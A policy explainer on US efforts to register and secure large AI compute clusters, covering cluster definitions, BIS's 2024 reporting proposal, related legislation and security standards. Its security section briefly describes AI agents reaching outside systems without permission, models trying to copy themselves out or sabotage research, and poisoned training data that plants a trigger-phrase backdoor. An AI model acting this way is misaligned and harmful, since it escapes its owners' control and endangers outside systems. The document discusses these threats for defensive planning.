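After choosing a unit, a regulator has to decide which chips to add together. The executive order, the 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule each defined that group differently.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 | BIS export rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data center | No condition | One data center or several "linked data centers" |
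| Connection | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | Sharing resources and workloads, including over digital links |
| Threshold | 10^20 OP/s for AI training | More than 10^20 OP/s for AI training, without sparsity | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Capacity that counts | The whole cluster | The whole cluster | The part provided to covered foreign companies |

In its notice, BIS did not explain why it dropped the single-site condition or raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Dropping the single-site condition brought more clusters under the rule, but the higher speed threshold could have excluded some.

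The number of clusters the 2024 definition covers depends on whether its 300-gigabit figure applies to each network port or to all of a machine's ports together, which BIS did not specify. A machine with eight H100s typically has eight 400-gigabit ports for traffic with other machines, and its A100 predecessor commonly had eight 200-gigabit ports. If the figure applies to each port, clusters of A100 machines met the executive order's definition but not the 2024 one, and an owner could join two halls with dozens of 200-gigabit lines and still call them separate clusters. If it applies to all the ports together, clusters of A100 machines met both definitions.

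The notice's proposed regulation also describes the connection as "data center networking", while its request for comments uses only "networking". This looks like a drafting slip, but the difference would matter a good deal if the single-site condition were removed.

Machines belong to the same cluster if any chain of fast links connects them. Two unrelated companies might each have a 400-gigabit line to the same internet exchange, a building where networks swap traffic. If any kind of networking counts, the exchange connects their machines into one cluster with no single owner. BIS can't have wanted that result. The words "data center" seem to prevent it, but they also make it unclear whether a private line between two distant data centers would count. The executive order avoided this problem because, under it, the chain stopped at the edge of the site.

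Under the 2026 rule, data centers count as linked if they operate as one unit, pooling their resources, balancing workloads between them and keeping copies of the same data, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", a phrase quoted in National Law Review. Because the test is based on how data centers operate together, an operator would gain little from installing slightly slower lines, and BIS would not have to revise a speed threshold whenever networks improved.

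But this test is harder to apply, because large cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and move work from busy sites to quiet ones. On a broad reading, a company's entire international cloud could count as one group of linked data centers. That may be tolerable in a rule that counts only certain customers' share, but in a domestic register it could make a company report many ordinary sites as one enormous cluster. The government would then learn little about where anyone could train a large model.

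Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. The firm also calls the method of aggregation a key issue for public comments, which BIS is accepting until mid-January 2027.

### Two halls on one campus

If two neighboring buildings on one campus each held 60,000 H100s, each would reach about 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers. They would exceed the threshold only together, at about 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s. Under the executive order, they would be counted together only if they were a "single" data center, a term the order left undefined.

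The 2024 wording works better in this case. If the company wanted to use both halls for one training run, it would almost certainly join them with lines faster than 300 gigabits per second, so they would count as one cluster. They would also count as linked under the 2026 definition if they shared work.

Campuses of this kind are becoming normal. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's Virgo network, introduced in 2026, is part of a plan to treat a whole campus of computing facilities as a single system.

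### Training one model at distant sites

Developers may want to use more than one campus because a single location may not have enough electricity, cooling or space. In October 2026, the company WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that customers can use as one logical cluster. According to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026), 12 strands of optical fiber connect the sites. A single channel on a modern fiber can carry 400 gigabits per second, and one strand can hold dozens of channels, so a connection like this could easily exceed the 2024 mark. This example comes from a product launch rather than a published training result.

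Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel through 83 kilometers of fiber. That is a long delay for chips that share the work of a single layer, because they exchange results many times within each training step, but it hardly matters for weight corrections, which sites can exchange once per step. Developers therefore tend to keep chips that share a layer at the same site and send only weight corrections over long distances.

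For the model with 100 billion weights described earlier, one set of corrections is 1,600 gigabits. If each step took 10 seconds and the sites sent one full set per step while they kept calculating, a line of 160 gigabits per second would be enough in principle, which is below the 2024 mark. A model ten times as large would need 1,600 gigabits per second at the same pace.

Researchers have also found ways to exchange corrections much less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps. The groups then combine their changes and all continue from the resulting model. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the sites in the example above exchanged corrections only every 500 steps, they would need about 0.3 gigabits per second,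 less than an office connection provides.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with Overlapping Communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues sent the changes in smaller portions, compressed them and let the chips keep working during the transfer. This cut the required bandwidth by about a factor of 100 for models on the scale of a billion weights, while keeping quality similar.

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect carried out a larger demonstration. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 eight-chip machines at a time, spread over three continents. The training data contained a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 in the 2024 proposal. The run showed that ordinary internet connections can support training at this scale, but not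 at the scale the proposal targeted.

Scaling the method up would not let a developer replace large clusters with thousands of small ones. Each site must hold a complete copy of the model, either on one machine or split across several with fast local connections, and a very large model requires many chips. Adding sites also tends to make training less efficient. A developer would more plausibly use a handful of large clusters with modest links between them.

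Five sites with 25,000 H100s each would have a combined speed of more than 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers. Under the executive order, they would be five separate clusters, each at about a quarter of the threshold. The same would be true under the 2024 proposal if every line between them ran at less than 300 gigabits per second. Under the 2026 definition, they would probably count as linked because they would share the work of one training run.

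A company might build five sites because no single utility could supply the power, but probably not just to avoid filing reports. The largest project in the country could then be missing from the register without anyone having tried to hide it. The government would still learn of the project through the separate duty to report a training run, if the developer reported honestly.

### Many tenants in one building

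Some data center companies supply only space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own machines. If each tenant has a separate network, the building contains several clusters under either the executive order or the 2024 proposal, and the landlord owns none of them. The register might list nothing at a site that appears as one large facility in a satellite image or on an electricity bill. To avoid false alarms, officials would need to know which buildings have many tenants.

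A cloud company's building is different because the company owns the machines and rents out time on them. The 2024 proposal would have treated the whole connected set as the cloud company's cluster, even if no customer could use more than a tenth of it. This makes sense for a rule about capacity, because the company could later give one customer the whole cluster. The 2026 rule has the opposite emphasis, so operators have to recalculate as customers come and go, and a permitted data center can cross the threshold without installing more chips.

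### One cluster with two owners

Suppose two companies each buy 60,000 H100s and connect them in one hall for a joint project. The cluster exceeds 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers, but neither company's share does. The 2024 proposal applied to anyone acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of a large enough cluster. It did not explain how to treat shares, so each company could argue that it possessed only half.

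Leasing creates a similar problem. An investment firm may own the chips while a cloud company operates them and an AI developer uses them all. The word "possession" suggests that the operator must report the cluster, while "acquiring" suggests that the investor must. BIS could have solved both problems by making every co-owner and operator responsible for reporting the whole cluster, and by giving each cluster an identification number so that officials did not count it twice. Without a rule like this, a company could also divide its chips among subsidiaries, since the proposal did not require adding up what related companies owned.

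The 2026 rule largely avoids this question because it depends on who receives the computing. It traces the customer's ownership to the ultimate parent, and BIS expects data centers to check for indirect ownership as well. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying this is to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A domestic register could trace owners in the same way.

### A fleet that only serves users

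A company that runs finished models for millions of users may have more chips than one that trains them. The executive order and the 2024 proposal measured a cluster by its maximum computing speed, so such a company's chips could count as a reportable cluster, depending mainly on how they were networked. One copy of a model may need fast links between only a few machines, and different copies don't have to communicate. An operator could therefore run 200,000 H100s as hundreds of small clusters, each far below the threshold.

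The same fleet would be more likely to count as linked under the 2026 definition, because spreading users' requests across sites is a way of balancing workloads. This fits the rule's purpose, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) raises concerns about computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. According to Legal 500, the exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images, video or software.

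Serving and training are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is much like answering users' requests, and machines with slow connections can do it. A fleet built for serving could do much of this work at night, when fewer people use it. The 2024 proposal included reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but its definition of a cluster still assumed that the machines would need a fast network.

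## The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024

The executive branch appears to have tried only once to set up a general register of domestic AI clusters. The attempt began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Under that order, BIS surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule in September, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule.

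### The executive order

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One was for companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These are large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The companies would have to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

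The other duty applied to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster. They would have to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not who was using it. A separate part of the order, with a different legal basis, dealt with the foreign customers of cloud companies.

The order required Commerce to define the size thresholds and update them regularly, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It also set interim thresholds of 10^20 OP/s for clusters and 10^26 operations for training runs. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s at 40% of top speed would reach in about a month. The developer of a dangerous biology model trained on 200 chips would therefore have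 had to report the model, even though the cluster was far too small to report. This partly answers the objection that a register of large clusters would miss such a model.

### The January 2024 survey

An executive order of this kind instructs officials, so companies did not have to report anything until the Commerce Department acted. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The bureau later called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

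The survey was narrower than the order. BIS explained in the Federal Register that September that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a large cluster but only rented it to others might not have received it. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), issued three days after the survey, also describes cluster reporting as a duty of developers, who "must likewise report large computing clusters able to train these systems."

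BIS had therefore required some companies to report, but only once, and only companies it already knew about. A register also has to cover owners the government has not identified and stay current, and BIS wrote the September proposal to do both.

### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS released the proposal on September 9, published it two days later and gave the public until October 11 to comment. Companies would have had to follow these steps:

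1. **Notice.** By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, a company emails BIS if it carried out a reportable activity in the quarter just ended or plans one within the next six months. Reportable activities are training runs and clusters above the thresholds.
2. **Questions.** BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. **Corrections.** If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a revised one. BIS can repeat this step until the answer is complete.
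4. **Clarification.** If BIS has follow-up questions, the company has seven days to answer, though it can ask for more time.
5. **Negative reports.** For seven quarters after a notice, a company with nothing new to report emails BIS to confirm that. It can then stop until it has another reportable activity.

Suppose a company had planned to acquire a cluster of 120,000 H100s on December 1, 2025. The April notice would have covered plans only up to October 15, so the company would first have reported the cluster on July 15. If BIS had sent questions on August 1, the answers would have been due on August 31. The company would have listed the cluster again on October 15, since December 1 was still within six months. The notice due on January 15, 2026, would have covered the acquisition because it took place in the quarter just ended. If the company then had no other reportable activity, it would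 have filed its seven negative reports from April 2026 through October 2027.

Under this schedule, BIS would have learned of a planned activity three to six months in advance, depending on where the date fell in the quarter. That notice is useful for a training run, which outsiders can't easily predict, but less useful for a new cluster, because the owner usually needs power contracts and permits well before then. BIS might have learned of a cluster sooner if "developing" one included constructing the building, but BIS did not define the word.

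The draft also left a gap for clusters that already existed. The executive order covered anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, while BIS's draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, all of which are events. Read literally, the rule would have exempted a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and planned no other reportable activity, so the register might have started without many of the largest clusters. BIS probably did not intend this, since its explanation of the rule includes companies that "have developed" large clusters. It could have closed the gap by adding the word "possessing".

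### Questions about models

BIS listed four topics that its questions had to address:

- activities related to training or developing dual-use foundation models, and the physical and digital protection of the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to improve safety
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns

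The list does not mention a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required owners to report both. A company's first notice might not have included them either, because it only had to identify the company's reportable activities. As drafted, the rule therefore did not guarantee that the government would learn either fact. BIS could still have asked for them, since it planned to send each company instructions after the first notice and said that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

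Because BIS's listed questions focused on models, most would not have applied to a cloud company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own. Such a company could not have answered questions about its customers' red-teaming, and BIS listed no questions about who those customers were.

### How many companies and how much work

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies." That description is plausible, because reaching 10^20 OP/s with 8-bit numbers would take 50,500 H100s, which would cost about $1.5 billion at roughly $30,000 each. In principle, the rule also applied to universities, research centers and individuals.

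The lower end of the range is surprising, because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS gave one range for models and clusters together, and noted that "all or virtually all models in use" were below the threshold for training runs. It did not say how many companies had a large enough cluster, the number that matters most for a register.

BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. If only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. Either amount is small for a company that can spend more than a billion dollars on chips.

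Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for limited government, nevertheless called the requirements burdensome and warned that they could stifle innovation. The hours alone do not support that complaint. The complaint would have been more persuasive if the thresholds had stayed the same while chips became faster and cheaper, because smaller companies would then have had to report. BIS acknowledged that more companies would have to report over time, and suggested that it could limit the increase by updating the thresholds.

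### Confidentiality

The foundation also warned that the rule would threaten proprietary business information. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) prohibits the government from disclosing what companies report in such surveys unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense.

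This protection is fairly strong against deliberate publication, but it can't prevent theft. Companies would have sent their first notices by email, and a single stolen message could have revealed plans for a cluster months before the company announced it. BIS left open how companies would submit their detailed answers, so it could have chosen a more secure method for those.

Companies also had reason to wonder whether BIS itself would use the reports for export controls. The law firm Winston & Strawn observes in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities whose export to China it might want to restrict. BIS runs both the surveys and the export controls, and the proposed rule did not prohibit it from using survey answers for the controls. This might have helped the government, but it gave companies an incentive to answer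 as narrowly as they could.

### Does the Defense Production Act allow it?

The main legal dispute was whether the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial preparedness, could support a permanent duty to report on AI. The Act lets the President obtain information and require reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer it. This power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security has long used it to survey industries about production, supply chains, finances and research.

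BIS argued that AI matters to this purpose because manufacturers already use it in aircraft, missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software. More capable models could improve those products, and other countries are working to put such models into their own defenses. BIS said the US government therefore needs to know how many companies are developing the models or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because the armed forces can't depend on one that fails unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. It must also prepare for hostile groups that might use such models to make weapons.

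Critics thought the administration was using a defense law for a much broader purpose. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors free markets, pointed out that the executive order was partly a response to concerns about "algorithmic discrimination" and job losses, but its reporting requirements relied on the DPA, a Cold War law about national defense. Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the proposal an abuse of the DPA and asked BIS to withdraw it.

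*Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Government Contracts, offers a more neutral explanation of BIS's emphasis on defense. It suggests that the emphasis may have been practical, since BIS's power to conduct surveys comes from the DPA. Agencies naturally explain rules in terms of the statutes that authorize them, so this practical explanation does not show that the defense reasons were insincere. The order also aimed to address discrimination and job losses, but those aims do not settle whether the defense reasons were sincere, because the proposed rule does not cover either topic.

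A better objection is that the rule had no end date. A study normally ends when it reaches a conclusion, whereas quarterly reports that continue for as long as a company is large enough look more like supervision. BIS had already said that AI was changing so fast that it needed an "ongoing assessment". The wording of the DPA gives this some support. It mentions reports and record-keeping without a time limit, and it states that the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that the power covers other things too. But any other use still has to help administer the DPA, and red-teaming results are harder to fit into that purpose than a count of chips.

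The requirement to report clusters was probably the easiest part of the rule to defend. BIS has always used surveys to do something close to counting an industry's productive capacity, and a large cluster is productive capacity much as a shipyard is. A rule requiring only each cluster's owner, location and size would have avoided most of the argument about whether the government was using a defense law to regulate the safety of AI models.

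No court decided the question. Judges would have had to interpret the DPA for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024 that they should not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. But the DPA gives the President "discretion" to decide what information is necessary or appropriate, which would have helped BIS. LawAI, a research institute, concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal.

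### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the proposal, on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his AI policy. The AGORA database now lists the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct.

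BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. Withdrawal would make little practical difference, since a proposed rule does not bind anyone. BIS cited three sources of authority: the DPA, a 2012 executive order that delegated DPA powers to Commerce, and Executive Order 14110. Revoking that last order ended the instruction to collect reports on AI but did not by itself remove the general power to survey industry.

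A later administration could therefore start again fairly quickly if the president wanted the reports and the DPA's information powers were in force. It could send a survey first, as BIS did in January 2024, and write a permanent rule afterward. The following president could abandon that rule just as easily, which is the main practical reason to put the duty in a statute.

### Attempts to write the duty into law

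In April 2024, while the order was still in force, four US senators wrote to colleagues working on AI legislation to propose a statute. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King asked them to consider a "permanent framework" against extreme risks involving biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They wanted it to cover only the most advanced future models.

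The senators' framework would require companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development to report large purchases or large-scale use and to check who their customers are. The senators suggested that the threshold could "potentially" be the one in Executive Order 14110. They left open who would receive the reports, listing Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency and a committee of several agencies as possibilities.

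If sellers report, the government can learn about a large purchase even when the buyer does not report it. But a seller may not know how the buyer will connect the chips, and the buyer could purchase from several suppliers in amounts each too small to report.

In December 2024 the same four senators, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill again made owners responsible for reporting their clusters. Anyone who owned a "covered data center" would have to report their name and the center's location to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A covered data center was a set of machines at one site with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s, the same figure as in the executive order.

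Unlike the executive order, the bill did not require owners to report how much computing power they had. Officials would have known that every site on the list was above the threshold, but not by how much. They also would not have learned when an owner expanded a site. The list would have been enough to warn owners about an attack, but of little use for planning or for checking whether chips had gone missing.

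The bill's penalties were much heavier than the DPA's. It provided for civil fines of up to $1 million a day, while someone who willfully fails to answer a DPA survey faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An owner who hid a cluster for a month could have owed $30 million, about 2% of the price of 50,500 H100s. For a large company, the total would have begun to matter after several months, but the daily fine would also have given it a reason to correct an honest mistake quickly.

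The office that kept the register could also have reviewed advanced AI models before release and prohibited any that posed insufficiently mitigated risks in the areas the bill covered. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Owners of data centers would not have needed permission to build or operate them, but the bill combined registration with control over models, and some people fear that registration leads to control.

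*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, presents the bill as the first to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced models. The senators introduced it on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended and its unpassed bills expired. Romney, the lead sponsor, was also about to leave the Senate. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

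The 2026 bills on data center disclosure have different aims, but the one that covers ownership would also reveal how much power a site uses. Power use gives a rough estimate of the site's maximum computing capacity.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is considering a law that would collect some of the facts missing from BIS's list of questions. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said companies planning data centers would have to disclose who would operate them, where they would be and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they were bringing into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that operators would also have to disclose their electricity consumption. The government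 expects to introduce a data center bill in parliament in 2027.

Malaysia's main concern is whether companies are using the country to get around American export controls. Johari said that the disclosure requirement would apply only to GPUs covered by those controls. This limits the paperwork and suits the purpose, but the register of computing power would be incomplete, since a data center could hold any number of other chips without declaring them.

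The trade ministry is also collecting information about data centers' customers, but Johari said it did not yet have details from operators about those based in China. According to The Straits Times, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had not had to disclose such information before and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. Tan said that companies supplying only the building, power and cooling may have limited knowledge of who uses the machines. He said the government's first priority should be a secure and confidential way for operators to report.

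## Security requirements for large clusters

BIS's 2024 proposal would have required developers to report how they protected their training runs and model weights, but not to meet a security standard. A company that reported keeping its weights on an unguarded server would have fully complied. Under a security standard, storing weights that way would be a violation, but the government would also have to write the standard, check whether companies met it and punish those that didn't.

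No federal agency appears to have imposed a standard of this kind on domestic AI clusters. The closest attempt was an export rule that applied abroad and BIS never enforced. Most of the detailed work on what such a standard should contain has come from outside the government.

### What needs protection

The model weights are the most obvious target, and there are usually many copies of them. Hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers therefore save the state of a training run at regular intervals so that they can restart from the last save. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains a copy of the unfinished model, so a thief could steal the model before the run ends.

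An attacker might sabotage a model instead of copying it. The attacker could add chosen examples to the training data that teach the model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, to write software with a hidden flaw. Developers can screen outside data before using it, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues concede in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that no available method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's examples.

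Attackers can also get in through the servers themselves. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or reconfigure the server remotely. It runs its own software and keeps working when the main processor is off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in through these controllers can spread across a whole cluster because the same management network reaches every machine.

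Attackers can also target the building or the people who work in it. They might cut the cooling, bribe a technician or get an accomplice hired. Some valuable information isn't kept in one place that can be guarded. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a researcher can give away an important training method in a brief conversation.

Finally, a cluster's owner may have to protect outsiders from the AI running on it. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that their own AI agents had reached outside systems without permission, and supporters of containment rules cite these incidents. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the cluster or sabotage research as an insider threat. They expect defenses against foreign spies to mostly work against such a model too, although their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

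### RAND's five security levels

In 2023, Alstott asked Congress to make owners secure large clusters adequately, but he did not define "adequately". He later helped write the best-known attempt to define it, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which deals only with the theft of weights. It sorts attacks into five classes by the skill, money and infrastructure behind them, and defines a security level for each class as the protection that would probably stop attacks in that class.

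RAND then lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and scores how feasible each is for each class of attacker. It assigns each protective measure to the lowest security level at which attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Almost anyone could use some of the methods, such as plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but eight are probably feasible only for states.

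| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
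| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations that those states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The most advanced attackers are far more capable than ordinary criminals. Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 operation as comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with up to $1 billion. A level 4 operation is one that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year.

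The independent layers exist because a capable attacker will get through some of them. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, two would fail together once in 100 attempts and four once in 10,000. This holds only if the failures are unrelated, which is hard to arrange when one administrator can switch off several layers. It also assumes that the attacker can't bypass the layers. RAND stresses that an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights can make all other protection worthless.

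RAND based its security levels largely on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed profoundly about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. RAND says its lists are not a compliance standard. A legislator could copy level 2 into law with some confidence, but copying level 4 would mean taking a side on a question that experts still dispute.

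### What the top levels would demand

One contentious level 4 measure is a hardware limit on the total rate of outgoing data. Without it, an intruder could send out the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model through a single 400-gigabit-per-second network port in 40 seconds. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

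Text is compact, so a limit of one megabyte per second still allows roughly 250,000 tokens per second, which is ample for a research team but possibly far too little for a popular chatbot. A thief could also shorten each weight from 16 bits to 4 and finish copying them in about six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

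Another level 4 measure is confidential computing, in which the weights reach the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally and encrypts anything it sends out. Someone who has taken over the rest of the server should then see only encrypted data. The chip can also prove to an outside party which software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored this approach, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers generally do not promise that the hardware will withstand a physical attack.

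RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that is trying to make level 5 attainable, working with security staff from AI companies and data center operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

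Its draft standard would disconnect the network for developing the most sensitive models from all outside networks. Within that network, machines that handle the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" and run only software the developer had tested and signed. The buildings would follow part of the construction standard for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets, including shielding against faint radio signals from electronic equipment. Anyone entering the protected areas without an escort would need the highest of five staff clearances, and nobody would work there alone.

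Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility, and data above the outgoing limit would leave only on encrypted drives that someone physically carries. This conflicts with spreading training across several sites. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, two sites exchanged a full set of corrections every 500 steps, or every 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes). One set is as large as the model, so any line fast enough for the exchange could also carry out a stolen copy of the weights in the same time.

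Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit might make training across distant sites infeasible. They suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, and ask whether encrypted long-distance lines could be made safe enough to avoid the problem. Until someone answers that question, a mandate for level 5 might force developers to put more chips in one place while power shortages are pushing them to spread out.

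### Standards for whole data centers

Many security standards exist for ordinary data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined the most widely used ones and concluded that they were not designed for clusters that train AI models. Conventional defenses focus on traffic entering and leaving a building, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in volumes too large for the usual inspection equipment. The common standards also don't treat checkpoints as critical data, and few adequately address leaked radio signals.

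The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing standard instead of writing a new one. It suggests NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many government contractors already follow. Thiergart and colleagues based their draft on the same catalogue a month later, partly because companies that already use it would only have to deal with the differences.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published a year later, is NIST's first step toward them. NIST already has security guidance for the supercomputers that scientists use. The draft compares AI data centers with these supercomputers and identifies threats that the guidance does not cover. One is that several customers may share the same machines, so an intruder who escapes from one customer's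 workspace could reach another's data.

The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. Those are large omissions, given how concerned RAND's experts were about insiders. The draft is also voluntary for private companies.

A voluntary NIST document can become compulsory for companies that hold federal contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 in many cases, and that agencies may eventually write the new guidance into contracts too. This would not require a new statute, but it would not cover companies that sell nothing to the government, which is also true of the contract conditions that Matheny proposed in 2023.

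### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to tying a federal security standard to numbers of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced AI could bring large benefits around the world if trusted organizations ran it under secure conditions. It offered access to chips in return for providing those conditions.

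The rule divided the world into three groups of countries, which commentators called tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan and Britain, could buy chips for use in those countries almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get practically none, and neither could Macau. In the remaining countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, a buyer's obligations depended on how much it wanted:

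- A customer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.
- Larger purchases needed a license and counted toward a national cap, which Digital Policy Alert puts at 50,000 chips per country. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States.
- To go beyond the cap, a company needed BIS to approve it as a "validated end user", and to qualify it had to meet security conditions. According to the White House's summary, an approved company based in one of these countries could then buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

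The conditions covered cybersecurity, buildings, staff and regular reports on the chips. For cybersecurity, BIS relied on FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified information. RAND's level 4 requires FedRAMP High and many other measures, so a data center that met only FedRAMP High would have been some way short of level 4.

BIS would also have required a license to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer that kept its weights in the United States would not have needed a license, even if it secured them poorly.

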